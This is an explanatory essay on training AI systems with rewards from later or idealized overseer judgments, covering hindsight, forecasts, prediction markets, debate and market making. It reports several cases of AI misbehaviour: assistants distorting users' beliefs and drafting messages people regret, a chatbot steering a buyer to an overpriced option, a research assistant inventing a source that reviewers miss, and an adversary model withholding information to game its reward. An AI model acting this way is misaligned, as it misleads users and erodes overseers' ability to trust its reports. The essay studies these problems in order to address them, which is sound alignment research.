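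An extension of this test could vary the simulator. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) does something similar with simulated users, training one assistant on each simulator and judging the simulators by how the assistants perform with real people. Comparing simulators this way would catch the consistent errors described above, which measures of average accuracy can hide. *SimulatorArena* (2025), for instance, compares simulated users' ratings with human ones on mathematics tutoring and document writing. It reports correlations of 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for writing, but calculates them across 27 groups of conversations. Errors that cancel within a group still matter in training, which uses individual conversations.

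### What one look at the outcome leaves out

Even accurate hindsight shows the evaluator only how the chosen option turned out, not the alternatives. Liang and colleagues give an example of their own method failing for this reason. A customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks and wants to pay as little as possible. Option A has them for $950 and option B for $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight told the customer that only A qualified, and the customer bought it. The racks were adjustable, so the customer had no reason to complain and no way to discover the $180 overpayment from the outcome. Liang and colleagues also tested a fuller version, which they call oracle hindsight, that includes the alternatives, but outside a simulation nobody can observe the outcome of every choice a person didn't make.

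The same problem affects people who buy nothing. In the human study, they received no new information before the second rating, so this kind of hindsight would never reveal that a chatbot had talked someone out of a good purchase.

The outcome also gave an answer that nobody would need to revise, because a television's resolution doesn't depend on how long anyone thinks about it. So $e_1$ was probably very close to the limit verdict on whether the product met the requirement, and the experiments compare a poor first verdict with a nearly settled one. They don't show what happens when the second verdict is mistaken, as the week's review of the pension advice may have been.

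Liang and colleagues do have a theorem about looking further ahead. Suppose the evaluator sees $N$ steps of consequences, and the reward at each step lies between $\underline{r}$ and $\bar{r}$. Then leaving out the rest changes the comparison between two episodes by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r} - \underline{r})}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount per step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is 9 for $N = 0$, about 3.1 for $N = 10$ and under 0.05 for $N = 50$. So an evaluator who sees enough of the future will judge almost as if they had seen all of it.

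The theorem assumes that the evaluator's preferences stay fixed and that the consequences are accurate. Discounting does the rest of the work. If each step is a month, a loss in year twenty counts for about a hundred-billionth of the same loss today, so the pension owner's most important outcome would barely register. A discount closer to 1 would fix that, but the evaluator would then have to see much further ahead. (Outcomes that take years raise separate problems of what to train on in the meantime.)

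### When experience doesn't correct the verdict

Finding out is enough to change a television buyer's mind, but real consequences don't always have that effect. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for cases where the assistant might distort a person's beliefs or take over decisions that ought to reflect the person's own values. In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, users rated those with moderate or severe potential for this more favourably than average.

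They also found about 50 cases where people sent messages that the assistant had drafted or coached them to write, often to partners or relatives. Many soon regretted it, and one wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition". Among the rated conversations, those with signs of this kind of harm got much less approval than average, so hindsight had the effect one would hope for here.

Hindsight didn't help with false beliefs. In about 50 other cases, people had come to believe conspiracy theories or other distorted accounts of reality, and many appeared to have acted on them. Some lost money, damaged relationships or became isolated, but most went on believing. Rated conversations with signs that the assistant had led someone to a false belief got more approval than average. These data are observational, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so they can't show what the same person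 would have thought of a better answer. Still, they suggest that hindsight helps only if the chatbot doesn't influence how the evaluator interprets the outcome.

RLHS doesn't guarantee that feedback given in hindsight will train better behaviour. Its simulator never sees the conversation, but its evaluator rates the service based on both the conversation and the outcome. If the chatbot has persuaded someone that every setback proves a conspiracy, an accurate report of a setback will strengthen that belief. A trainer could ask a different person to judge the outcome, though that person may know less about what the user wanted.

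Real outcomes can also reveal very little about the advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group talked about hobbies. About 95% returned two to three weeks later, which suggests that collecting later feedback from real people is feasible. Three-quarters of those who had received advice said they had followed it, but their well-being was no different from the control group's. Using later well-being as the reward would therefore, on average, not have favoured the advice over a chat about hobbies. A direct rating of the advice might be more informative, because well-being depends on many other things.

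The advice had temporarily lowered well-being, so an immediate measurement would have made it look worse than it did a few weeks later. Measuring too early can also make an AI look better than it should. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), conversations with an AI that sought a relationship improved people's mood by 2.5 percentage points more than conversations with one that avoided it. The benefit shrank over repeated conversations, and psychosocial health did not improve. A rating after the first conversation would have favoured the relationship-seeking AI, and even a rating the next morning might have.

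Some effects may not show up in ratings of the AI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,400 US adults, most of whom had twelve conversations with an AI over three weeks. The harm described in its title is to people's relationships with each other, and an evaluator asked about the AI's last answer could easily miss it.

### Thinking longer without seeing the outcome

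Often no outcome is available, and the evaluator can only think or look things up. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, collected quick and slow judgments from the same people on the same questions. In one task, participants estimated which of two quantities was larger, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. They had 15 seconds to give a probability, then another 60 seconds to change it, and then another 180. In the other task, they judged whether a politician's statement was true. They could search the web, and the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

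This gives a real sequence of $e_0$, $e_1$ and $e_2$ for each person and question. The estimation task produced 18,577 judgments from 619 people, and the political task produced 7,974 from 594. Slow judgments were more accurate on average, but by less than Evans and colleagues had hoped. People could stop early, and each slow judgment started from the answer already given, so the study may understate how much judgments would change if people considered the question carefully and afresh.

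Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* describes a project that aimed to predict people's slow judgments from many quick ones and a few slow ones. If that worked, a trainer could pay for a few careful evaluations and let a model estimate the rest. The paper connects the project to distillation, which means training a fast system to predict the judgments that people reach by a slower process.

The table gives the mean squared error of the predictions, where lower is better. In the last column, the training data kept the slow judgment for only 3% of person-question pairs.

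| Task | Always guess 50% | Best method, all slow judgments in training | Best method, 3% of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimation | 0.138 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Political statements | 0.137 | 0.123 | 0.127 |

The predictions beat guessing by 29% on estimation but only 10% on politics. Removing nearly all the slow judgments reduced that advantage by only about a third, which is encouraging for the general idea, although the advantage was already small.

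Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset was a poor test, because quick and slow judgments were too similar and differences between people were hard to tell from noise. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the algorithms also learned little from the wording. One of the best methods ignored both the wording and the person, and pooled everyone's answers to the same question. Current language models understand such questions far better than anything available in 2018, so the weak predictions are little evidence of what is possible now. The similarity of quick and slow judgments is harder to dismiss, because it comes from the people. Training a system on the slower judgments instead of the quick ones will make little difference if a few more minutes barely change people's answers.

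Evans and colleagues also studied only the prediction of slow judgments and didn't train a system to act on them. Their results therefore can't show that reflection improves behaviour, while the shopping experiments do show this for hindsight.

### Does reflection make evaluators agree?

If evaluators agreed more after further thought, a trainer could take that as a sign that their judgments were becoming stable. Evans and colleagues found that quick judgments were often near 50% and moved toward 0% or 100% with more time. Judgments that were confident from the start were less likely to change.

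Greater confidence doesn't imply greater agreement. Suppose two people both give a true statement a 50% chance because neither knows anything about it. After several minutes, one says 90% and the other 40%. Their average squared error has fallen from 0.25 to 0.185, so they have become more accurate as a pair, but they now disagree by 50 percentage points.

If two evaluators both keep getting more accurate on a factual question, their disagreement can't keep growing, because two answers that are close to the truth must be close to each other. Questions about what counts as good advice may have no common answer for evaluators to approach. Two careful evaluators could disagree more the longer they spend on a case, as each works out what their own values imply.

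## What can a system be trained on while the outcome is still years away?

Buyers in the shopping experiments learned within minutes whether they had made a mistake, but the outcome of the pension advice is still twenty years away. Until a later verdict arrives, the trainer needs a provisional reward. A person or a model can forecast the verdict. Traders can bet on it, and the trainer can use the resulting price. An early measurement, such as the fund's first-year return, may predict the outcome. Overseers can also review a small random sample of cases exhaustively and use the results to correct quicker ratings of the rest.

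### When a forecast is good enough

A forecast can be quite wrong and still train a system correctly. Let $v(a)$ be the average later verdict that action $a$ would lead to, and let $b(a)$ be the forecast's average error for that action. The average provisional reward is then

$$f(a) = v(a) + b(a).$$

If the forecaster rates every option 0.2 too high, the order of the options stays the same, and any training method that compares each reward with the average reward for that situation cancels the error.

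Training on forecasts can favour the wrong action when the forecast's error $b$ depends on the action $a$. Suppose provider X would eventually earn 0.6 and provider Y 0.5. The forecaster rates X correctly but is misled by Y's polished brochure into rating Y 0.65, so training favours Y. A forecast is therefore a safe substitute for the eventual outcome if its error is the same for every action available in a given situation.

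A forecast can also mislead when it is accurate about the cases it describes. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives the example of a health intervention that works but is politically feasible only when mortality is high. A market may then correctly predict higher mortality with the intervention than without it. Similarly, if an adviser mostly recommends switching pension plans to firms whose funds are already in trouble, a forecast could correctly predict worse results for the firms advised to switch, even if switching helps them.

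| | Good outcome after switching | Good outcome after staying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Troubled fund | 36 of 90 firms (40%) | 3 of 10 firms (30%) |
| Sound fund | 9 of 10 firms (90%) | 72 of 90 firms (80%) |
| All firms | 45% | 75% |

Switching helps both kinds of firm by ten percentage points. But a forecaster who sees only the advice will predict 45% for switching and 75% for staying, and a system trained on those forecasts will learn to recommend staying. The trainer can prevent this by showing the forecaster the state of the fund, or by having the system choose its advice at random in some cases. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that schemes that use markets to make decisions need this randomness anyway, because every action must have some chance of being chosen.

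An early measurement that predicts the final outcome may stop predicting it once a system is trained on that measurement. For example, first-year returns may predict twenty-year results well among funds that human advisers have picked. But a system rewarded for first-year returns will also find funds that take large risks or postpone their charges, and the correlation may not hold for those funds.

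### Reviewing a few cases in full

Random reviews can remove a forecast's error even if the error depends on the action. Suppose the forecast for some kind of advice is 0.8 and a thorough review would give 0.5. Overseers review a random 5% of cases. Every case gets the forecast as its reward, and each reviewed case also gets a correction of (review − forecast)/0.05, which here is −6. Out of twenty cases, nineteen receive 0.8 and one receives −5.2, so the average is 0.5.

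The drawback is that these rewards are noisy. Their standard deviation is about 1.3, more than four times the error they correct, so the trainer needs many more cases. Sampling also saves money but doesn't shorten the wait for the outcome. A reviewer can check the provider's fees properly this month, but can't find out what will happen to the fund in year nine.

### Betting on a judgment that rarely takes place

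In *Of arguments and wagers* (2014), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different way to reduce the need for long reviews. In his example, Alice and Bob disagree about the minimum wage, and Judy has to arbitrate. Alice and Bob bet on what Judy would conclude if she spent long enough on the question.

Suppose Alice and Bob each think they have a two-thirds chance of winning, so each will risk two points to win one. Judy accepts both bets. If she decides for Alice, she pays Alice one point and collects two from Bob. If she decides for Bob, she pays Bob one point and collects two from Alice. She gains one point either way, so her profit gives her no reason to favour either side.

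Judy now raises the stakes. Alice and Bob may become more cautious until they would bet at nearly the same odds, in which case Judy adopts those odds as her estimate without hearing the argument. Or they may keep disagreeing until her profit from the bets covers her time, and she hears them out. In Christiano's version, they bet points, each worth perhaps a minute of her attention, so a ten-hour hearing requires a profit of 600 points. If Alice and Bob each give their own side a two-thirds chance, each must risk 1,200 points to win 600. A smaller disagreement requires larger stakes. If both put their chances at 60%, each must risk 1,800 points to win 1,200.

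Alice and Bob lose points to Judy whenever they disagree, so they would often do better to talk it over, do more research or ask an expert. If they agree that there is a 70% chance Judy would side with Alice, a trainer can use 0.7 as the provisional reward for a system that argued Alice's case.

The scheme also lets people break a question into parts. If Alice and Bob disagree about the number of trees in North America, they can bet separately on Canada, the United States and Mexico, then on either side of the Mississippi, and eventually on a single hill, where Judy can count the trees. If a total is wrong, at least one of its parts must be wrong too, so whoever defends it keeps losing bets. Christiano suggests that with $N$ comparable claims, nobody should stake more than about $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the points on any one of them (a tenth for 100 claims), or luck will matter too much.

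Christiano designed this for overseeing very intelligent machines, where the overseer has much less time to spare than the arguers. But, as he says, the bets are about what Judy will believe. If Alice and Bob both know that a certain bad statistic always convinces her, they will agree on odds that reflect her mistake. They may also misjudge her verdict in the same way, and because they agree, no hearing takes place. Holding a few hearings at random would expose their shared misjudgment but not Judy's own mistake. And if Judy can revise her verdict later, the bets need a settlement date, and the odds are a forecast only of her verdict on that date.

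### Paying forecasters when nothing ever resolves

Some questions will never get even a rare hearing. Srinivasan and colleagues designed a market for these. Participants arrive one at a time. Each has some private information, sees all the earlier forecasts and reports a probability. After every report the market closes with a small probability $\alpha$. The last $k$ participants get a flat fee, and the market pays each of the others

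$$\sum_i r_i \ln\frac{q_i^{(t)}}{q_i^{(t-1)}},$$

where $q^{(t)}$ is that participant's forecast, $q^{(t-1)}$ is the one before it, $r$ is the last forecast of all, and $i$ runs over "yes" and "no". Someone who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% earns about 0.17 if the market closes at 80% and loses about 0.17 if it closes at 40%.

The final forecast stands in for the truth because the last participant has seen the most information. The people who come just before get the flat fee because they could otherwise exaggerate, pull the last forecast towards their own and profit from the agreement. When at least $k$ further reports separate a participant from the final forecast, the independent information in those reports dilutes any exaggeration. The bound on how far anyone can shift the final forecast shrinks in proportion to $(1-\delta)^k$, where $\delta$ measures how informative the least informed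 participant is. With $\delta = 0.1$, twenty further reports reduce the bound to about an eighth.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting if everyone else is honest. They assume five things. Participants are rational and indifferent to risk, and all of them know this. They start from the same prior beliefs. Different private information always leads to different forecasts. Given the true answer, one person's information reveals nothing about another's. Finally, nobody's information is negligible or overwhelming. There are other equilibria, such as everybody reporting the same number regardless of what they know, but then nobody improves on the previous forecast and everybody earns zero.

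Independence is the assumption most likely to fail if the participants are language models. If fifty copies of one model all misread the same fee schedule, they will reach a confident final forecast and earn money for agreeing with it. Using different models may not help much. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic found that most leading models added little diversity to a group, and that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made similar predictions. Accurate forecasters will make similar predictions anyway, so this doesn't prove that the models share the same mistakes, but it gives a designer little reason to assume that their mistakes are independent.

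Nobody had tested the design with real participants when Srinivasan and colleagues published it, and they called such tests the most important next step. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organisers settled at its final prices because the replications took too long. The market predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. But the traders had believed that real results would settle their bets, so this doesn't show how people trade when they know the final price will settle them. The paper also argues that an ordinary market settled at its own price is a bubble with no underlying value. Srinivasan's design is less vulnerable to this problem because it closes at random and puts distance between participants, but there is still a concern about what anchors the forecasts.

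Reciprocal scoring is simpler. Forecasters predict what other forecasters will say, and earn more the closer they get. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this might work because, if forecasters all expect one another to aim for accuracy, the accurate answer is the natural one to converge on. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) found some evidence for it in *Reciprocal Scoring*, where they randomly assigned people to this method or to ordinary scoring against real outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group.

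That comparison required questions with known answers. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends the method for long-range scenarios that nobody can score objectively. In those scenarios, a shared misconception could last for decades, because a forecaster who recognized it would lose money by saying so.

### Faults that surface late

Another problem with rewards that depend on later discoveries is that some faults take longer to surface than others. Suppose a coding assistant can do a job in two ways, and the trainer checks the record after a year.

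| | Type A | Type B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Faulty actions | 200 | 150 |
| Faults found within a year | 100 | 150 |
| Apparent fault rate | 10% | 15% |
| Share of faults that surface within a year | 50% | 100% |
| Corrected fault rate | 20% | 15% |

A trainer who counts every unresolved case as sound will conclude that A is safer, and training will shift the assistant towards the worse option. The correction divides the number of faults found, $D$, by the number of actions $n$ and by the share of faults that surface within the time elapsed, $F(t)$:

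$$\hat{p} = \frac{D}{n\,F(t)}.$$

For A this gives $100/(1{,}000 \times 0.5)$, or 20%. To build this correction into the reward, the trainer can count each fault found in A as −2 and each one found in B as −1, which makes the averages −0.20 and −0.15. If the actions differ in age, the denominator becomes the sum of $F(t_i)$ over all of them. Suppose half of the A actions are six months old, and 30% of faults surface by that age. The trainer should then expect to have found 80 faults, and the estimate is again $80/(500 \times 0.5 + 500 \times 0.3)$, or 20%.

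All of this depends on knowing $F$, which can't be estimated from the one-year record. The 100 faults found in A could equally be all of its faults, half of 200, or a tenth of 1,000. If the trainer believes that more than two-thirds of A's faults surface within a year, A still looks better than B after the correction. $F$ is usually estimated from the record of older actions of the same kind. As with the older cases of financial advice, any fault that takes longer to appear than the record goes back is missing from it, and a new kind of action has no record at all. Training makes this problem worse because it keeps changing what the system does.

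Even a correct $F$ helps little when it is small. If only 5% of A's faults surfaced in the first year, the trainer would expect to find ten, and one fault more or fewer would change the estimated fault rate by two percentage points. A full review of a random sample can help, provided that reviewers can find faults that haven't yet caused trouble. Among 100 randomly chosen A actions, they should find about 20 faults, half of them already known, which gives a rough estimate of both the fault rate and $F$.

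Leaving out the unresolved cases biases the data. In the example, the only cases resolved after a year are the faults, so both types would appear to fail every time. The same happens with forecasting questions. Of 100 questions asking whether something will happen by December, the only ones resolved by June may be those where it has already happened, and a model trained on them would learn to answer "yes". Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, avoided this in their test by using only questions originally due to close before they assembled the data.

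### Training language models to forecast

Their paper belongs to a growing body of work that trains language models on real events, usually with the Brier score as the reward. For a yes-or-no question, this is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better and always guessing 50% scores 0.25. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the probability it believes.

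Turtel and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket and another 100,000 generated automatically. On 1,265 new questions, the median of seven of its forecasts scored 0.190 (lower is better), compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, which had recently been a leading model, and 0.151 for Polymarket's prices. Where an active market exists, its price may therefore be a better provisional reward than a model's forecast.

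Small details of training can ruin the probabilities. GRPO, a popular method, samples several answers to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, show that for large groups the division shifts the probability that training aims at. Leaving out a small constant, the new target is

$$\tilde{q}(k) \propto \frac{q(k)}{\sigma_k},$$

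where $q(k)$ is the right probability for outcome $k$ given the evidence, and $\sigma_k$ is how much the rewards would vary if $k$ occurred. Suppose the right answer is 80% and the model's forecasts cluster closely around 80%. With the Brier score, the rewards vary four times as much if the answer turns out to be "no". That turns odds of 4 to 1 into 16 to 1, so training pushes the model towards 94%. When it gets there, the target has moved to about 98%.

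Turtel and colleagues saw this drift in practice. With the division, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without it. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) treats such extreme forecasts as a likely sign that a model isn't searching and reasoning properly. Xu (2026) adds in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to rationalise outcomes.

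Most of these projects avoid waiting by using past events from after the model's training data ends. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions about such events, with outcomes that came days to several weeks after the forecast. On 293 human-written questions, its Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179, better than a model seven times its size. Mantic trained an open model on about 10,000 past questions and raised its score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always guessing 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. The trained model scored slightly higher than the best general models in the comparison.

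*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) waits for real outcomes, but only for a day. Each evening it gives the model questions and stores its searches and forecasts. The following evening it looks up the answers, fills in the rewards and trains the model. Three open models improved over successive rounds of this delayed reward. The delay is short enough that the model hardly changes between making a forecast and being trained on it.

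Ye and colleagues had a model forecast the same event on several dates and scored every forecast against the one result, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. Their score adds up the squared errors for all possible answers, from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst. Giving every answer equal probability scored 0.771. Training reduced the model's score from 0.731 to 0.626, compared with 0.668 for a version trained on one date per event. The advantage of using several dates was largest for the earliest forecasts. It was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the result and 0.017 for those made in the last three days. That is encouraging for longer delays, although two weeks is far shorter than twenty years.

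The method is hard to extend to such delays because a model must not already know the answers to its training questions. Training on twenty-year outcomes that have already happened would require a model whose knowledge stops twenty years ago. The questions are also selected for having clear public answers. *Future-as-Label* discards any that its automated checker can't resolve with high confidence, and *FutureWorld* leaves unresolved ones out of the scoring. Few questions about whether advice was good, all things considered, would pass such a filter.

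Finally, the events in these questions don't depend on what the model does, whereas a provisional reward has to score a system's own actions. An error that affects one question in a thousand barely changes a Brier score. But if that error makes one kind of advice look better than it is, a system trained on the forecasts may learn to give that advice all the time.

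## Can reward be defined as what overseers would conclude under ideal conditions?

It is fairly easy to define reward as what overseers would conclude if they knew everything relevant and had as long as they needed to think, and people have done so in several ways. Training on that target is much harder. A forecast of a pension fund's value in twenty years can eventually be checked against the actual value, but a prediction of this idealized judgment never can, because no real overseers ever meet those conditions. A system can learn only from judgments people actually make, so it learns to predict what they conclude after limited thought, which may differ from what they would conclude under ideal conditions.

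### Who judges, with what information and for how long

The idea comes from moral philosophy. An ideal observer theory holds, roughly, that an action is right if an ideally placed judge would approve of it. The philosopher Jason Kawall notes that scholars have read David Hume and Adam Smith as holding such a theory. He calls a 1952 paper by Roderick Firth perhaps its best-known explicit defence.

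Firth's judge is imaginary, and an entry on the website of EPFL, a Swiss university, lists its six traits. The judge knows every nonmoral fact, can perceive or imagine all of them vividly, has no personal stake, isn't swayed by passion, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. The definition specifies nonmoral facts because it would be circular to define right actions by the approval of a judge who must already know which actions are right. If asked about the pension advice, Firth's judge would already know every fee and how each employee's retirement turns out, so the judge wouldn't need to wait for more evidence.

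In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started from real people. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Although Fred decided on A, his "volition" is B, because that is what he would choose if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on the volition of humankind as a whole, which he described as what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together.

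He set no number of years for this growing up. He used three rough measures of how far to trust the result:

- Spread is unpredictability. Fred may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and no amount of modelling will narrow it down.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred wouldn't want the banana if he got one, and would complain if he didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is today. At long distance he wouldn't be outraged by the conclusion, because he couldn't understand it at all.

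All three weaken the case for acting more than they weaken the case for holding back. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. When the extrapolation gets too chaotic, a young AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down safely, rather than guess.

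Paul Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) reduced the number of judges to one. Indirect normativity is Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure that identifies its goal instead of the goal itself. According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, the aim is to find a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to every outcome, starting with a mathematical model of a single human brain in a specified environment. The modelled person has a powerful computer to help them think, and the AI adopts whatever values they eventually settle on. Christiano didn't think this was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

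| | Who judges | With what information | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firth | An imaginary observer | Every nonmoral fact, vividly imagined | No duration, since the observer already knows everything |
| Yudkowsky | Humankind, growing up together | More than people know now, with faster thought | No fixed time, but a conclusion too remote to explain to people today counts for less |
| Christiano | A model of one human brain | Whatever the person can learn with a powerful computer | Until the person's values settle |

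All of these describe a goal or a standard, not a training method. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* explicitly sets aside present-day reinforcement learners, which might hijack their own reward, and considers a future AI whose utility function encodes the value of states of affairs. Someone training a model with today's methods needs a numerical reward for a specific piece of advice now, and debate and market making are two attempts to produce one.

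### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for competing answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the one the judge sides with. Proponents hope that people can tell which of two arguments is better even when they couldn't have answered the question themselves. If so, a short debate might lead the judge to the same conclusion as a much longer investigation.

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, proposed market making as an alternative to debate in *AI safety via market making*, and a commenter there compared the two using a sum. Suppose the judge needs the total of 1,024 numbers but can only add two at a time. One debater claims that the total is 5,000, with 2,600 from the first half of the list and 2,400 from the second. The judge can check that those two figures add up. The other debater says the figure for the first half is wrong, so the first debater has to give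 a figure for each half of that part, and they keep splitting the disputed part in this way. After ten splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up. The judge has then checked only ten additions, whereas computing the total would have taken 1,023.

As with Alice and Bob's bets on the number of trees in North America, this works because a wrong total must have a wrong part. Arguments about good advice may not divide so neatly, and a dishonest debater could support each claim with another forever or argue in a circle. Another commenter described a rule against this, under which a debater has to give up some score to have a disputed claim examined further. Debaters will regain that score if their claims rest on something the judge can check, but will keep losing score if their claims rest only on more claims.

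The judge also hears arguments only for the two positions the debaters chose, and may find a false argument more convincing than a true one. Market making removes the first limitation but not the second.

### One round of market making

Market making also needs a human judge and two models. The predictor forecasts what the judge will think at the end of the process, and the adversary produces arguments meant to move that forecast. Take the claim that the pension advice was good. With invented numbers, a session goes like this:

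1. The predictor hasn't heard any arguments yet. It gives an 80% chance that the judge will end up agreeing with the claim, so $p_1 = 0.8$.
2. The adversary can query the predictor, and it looks for the argument that will move the forecast furthest in either direction. It points out that the new provider charges a heavy exit fee.
3. The argument goes into the transcript. The predictor reads it and changes its forecast to $p_2 = 0.45$. The adversary earns the size of the change, $|0.8 - 0.45| = 0.35$. That completes one round.
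4. In the second round, the adversary argues the other way. The provider waives the fee after five years, and few of the staff leave sooner. The forecast rises to $p_3 = 0.6$, and the adversary earns 0.15.
5. In the third round, nothing the adversary can find moves the forecast, so the exchange stops.
6. The judge reads the whole transcript and gives the claim a probability of $p^* = 0.6$.
7. The trainer scores all the predictor's forecasts against the judge's answer, using the loss

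$$L_t = -p^* \ln p_t - (1-p^*)\ln(1-p_t).$$

The loss is lowest when the forecast equals the judge's final answer. In this example, the loss is 0.778 for the first forecast, 0.718 for the second and 0.673 for the third. Training therefore pushes the first forecast down from 0.8 towards 0.6. After enough sessions on enough questions, the predictor should give about 0.6 for a claim like this before it receives any arguments. The trainer then discards the adversary and keeps the predictor, whose forecast can serve as the reward for the advice.

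Hubinger got the idea from a prediction market. Suppose shares that pay a dollar if an event happens cost 80 cents, and shares that pay a dollar if it doesn't cost 20 cents. A trader who can lower the event's chance to 60% should buy the second kind, which will then be worth 40 cents. A trader who can raise the chance to 90% should buy the first kind. So if the price is stable and nobody can profit this way, it must already reflect everything traders could do to affect the event. In market making, the event is the judge's final opinion and the traders' actions are arguments. The process is therefore meant to reach a limit over arguments, which doesn't require waiting twenty years.

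The adversary must maximize only its reward for the current step. If it maximized its total reward, it might release information in small pieces to get more over many rounds. Hubinger thinks a designer could enforce this, because detecting whether a model plans several steps ahead at all is easier than detecting how far ahead it plans. He also suggests saving a copy of the adversary with each argument. If an argument was a lie, the adversary can question the saved copy in the next round, expose the contradiction and get a reward for the large shift that follows. This should remove the incentive to lie, at least when questioning can expose the lie.

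Running a session is much easier than showing that training on sessions works. In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, a 2024 student project, Holmes found that openly available language models could play the roles, but the training steps had not yet been implemented. In *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), language models trade with one another, and each moves a shared probability by adding evidence or reasoning. The resulting price reflects the models' collective belief about the truth, rather than a human judge's eventual belief. The worry about self-resolving markets, that similar models may share the same mistake, applies here too.

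### When the arguments run out too soon

In another example from the comments, a judge has to say how many of 1,000 flipped coins came up heads. The judge can look at only one coin at a time, and estimates the total as the heads seen so far plus half of the unseen coins. Suppose 540 coins are heads and the transcript has room for twenty coins. If the adversary reveals twenty at random and eleven are heads, the judge will say 11 + 490, or 501. The predictor can see every coin and could report 540, but because its task is to predict the judge, its best forecast is about 501.

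The commenter also doubted that training would ever settle in this case. Revealing a coin moves the judge's answer by half a head, so an adversary that reveals one at a time keeps getting reward. If the predictor gave the final answer at once, the adversary would get no reward, so it does better by keeping the predictor uncertain. Hubinger replied that an adversary that considers how its behavior affects the predictor's training isn't short-sighted in the sense he requires. The commenter objected that standard training doesn't guarantee that kind of short-sightedness, and Hubinger agreed that it would need an extra constraint.

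Hubinger had a better answer to the shortage of room, which was to let the adversary cite the predictor's own answers to smaller questions. The predictor has to give the right total for a list of one number, because the judge can look it up. If the predictor is right about every list shorter than $n$ but gives the wrong total for a list of $n$ numbers, the adversary can quote its answers for the two halves, and the judge can add them and see the error. So the predictor has to be right about lists of length $n$ as well, and by induction about lists of any length.

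The proof requires every question to lead to smaller ones. Otherwise, as the commenter pointed out, a predictor might wrongly hold that 8 − 5 = 2 because 2 + 5 = 8, and that 2 + 5 = 8 because 8 − 5 = 2. This requirement is easy to impose in arithmetic, but it isn't clear what the smaller questions would be for "was this good advice?"

### Learning what overseers fail to notice

In the coin example, we know the right answer is 540, but nobody knows what overseers would conclude under ideal conditions. Training on that ideal verdict is therefore harder than the example suggests.

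In the earlier example, an AI research assistant invents a source, and nothing the overseers read will ever expose it. Suppose that fully informed overseers would give its report 0.1, but the real ones give it 0.8, both at first and after a week's review. If a predictor that knows the source is invented forecasts the ideal verdict of 0.1, its squared error is $(0.1 - 0.8)^2 = 0.49$. If it forecasts 0.8, its error is zero. Training therefore penalises the predictor for giving the ideal verdict and teaches it which faults the overseers miss. More data of the same kind will only reinforce this.

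The outlook improves if deeper reviews catch some invented sources. The predictor's training data will then include reports that scored badly because someone found the invention, and it might learn to predict low scores even for reports whose invented sources nobody has found. But it might instead learn to predict low scores only for the kinds of invention that reviewers catch. Both rules fit every recorded verdict, so the trainer can't tell from the data which one the predictor has learned.

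Market making reduces this problem because the adversary earns a large reward if exposing the invented source changes the forecast. This helps as long as the adversary knows the source is invented and the judge can follow the argument. If the judge couldn't recognise a fault even when someone pointed it out, the predictor is still forecasting an uninformed verdict.

### Extrapolating from repeated scrutiny

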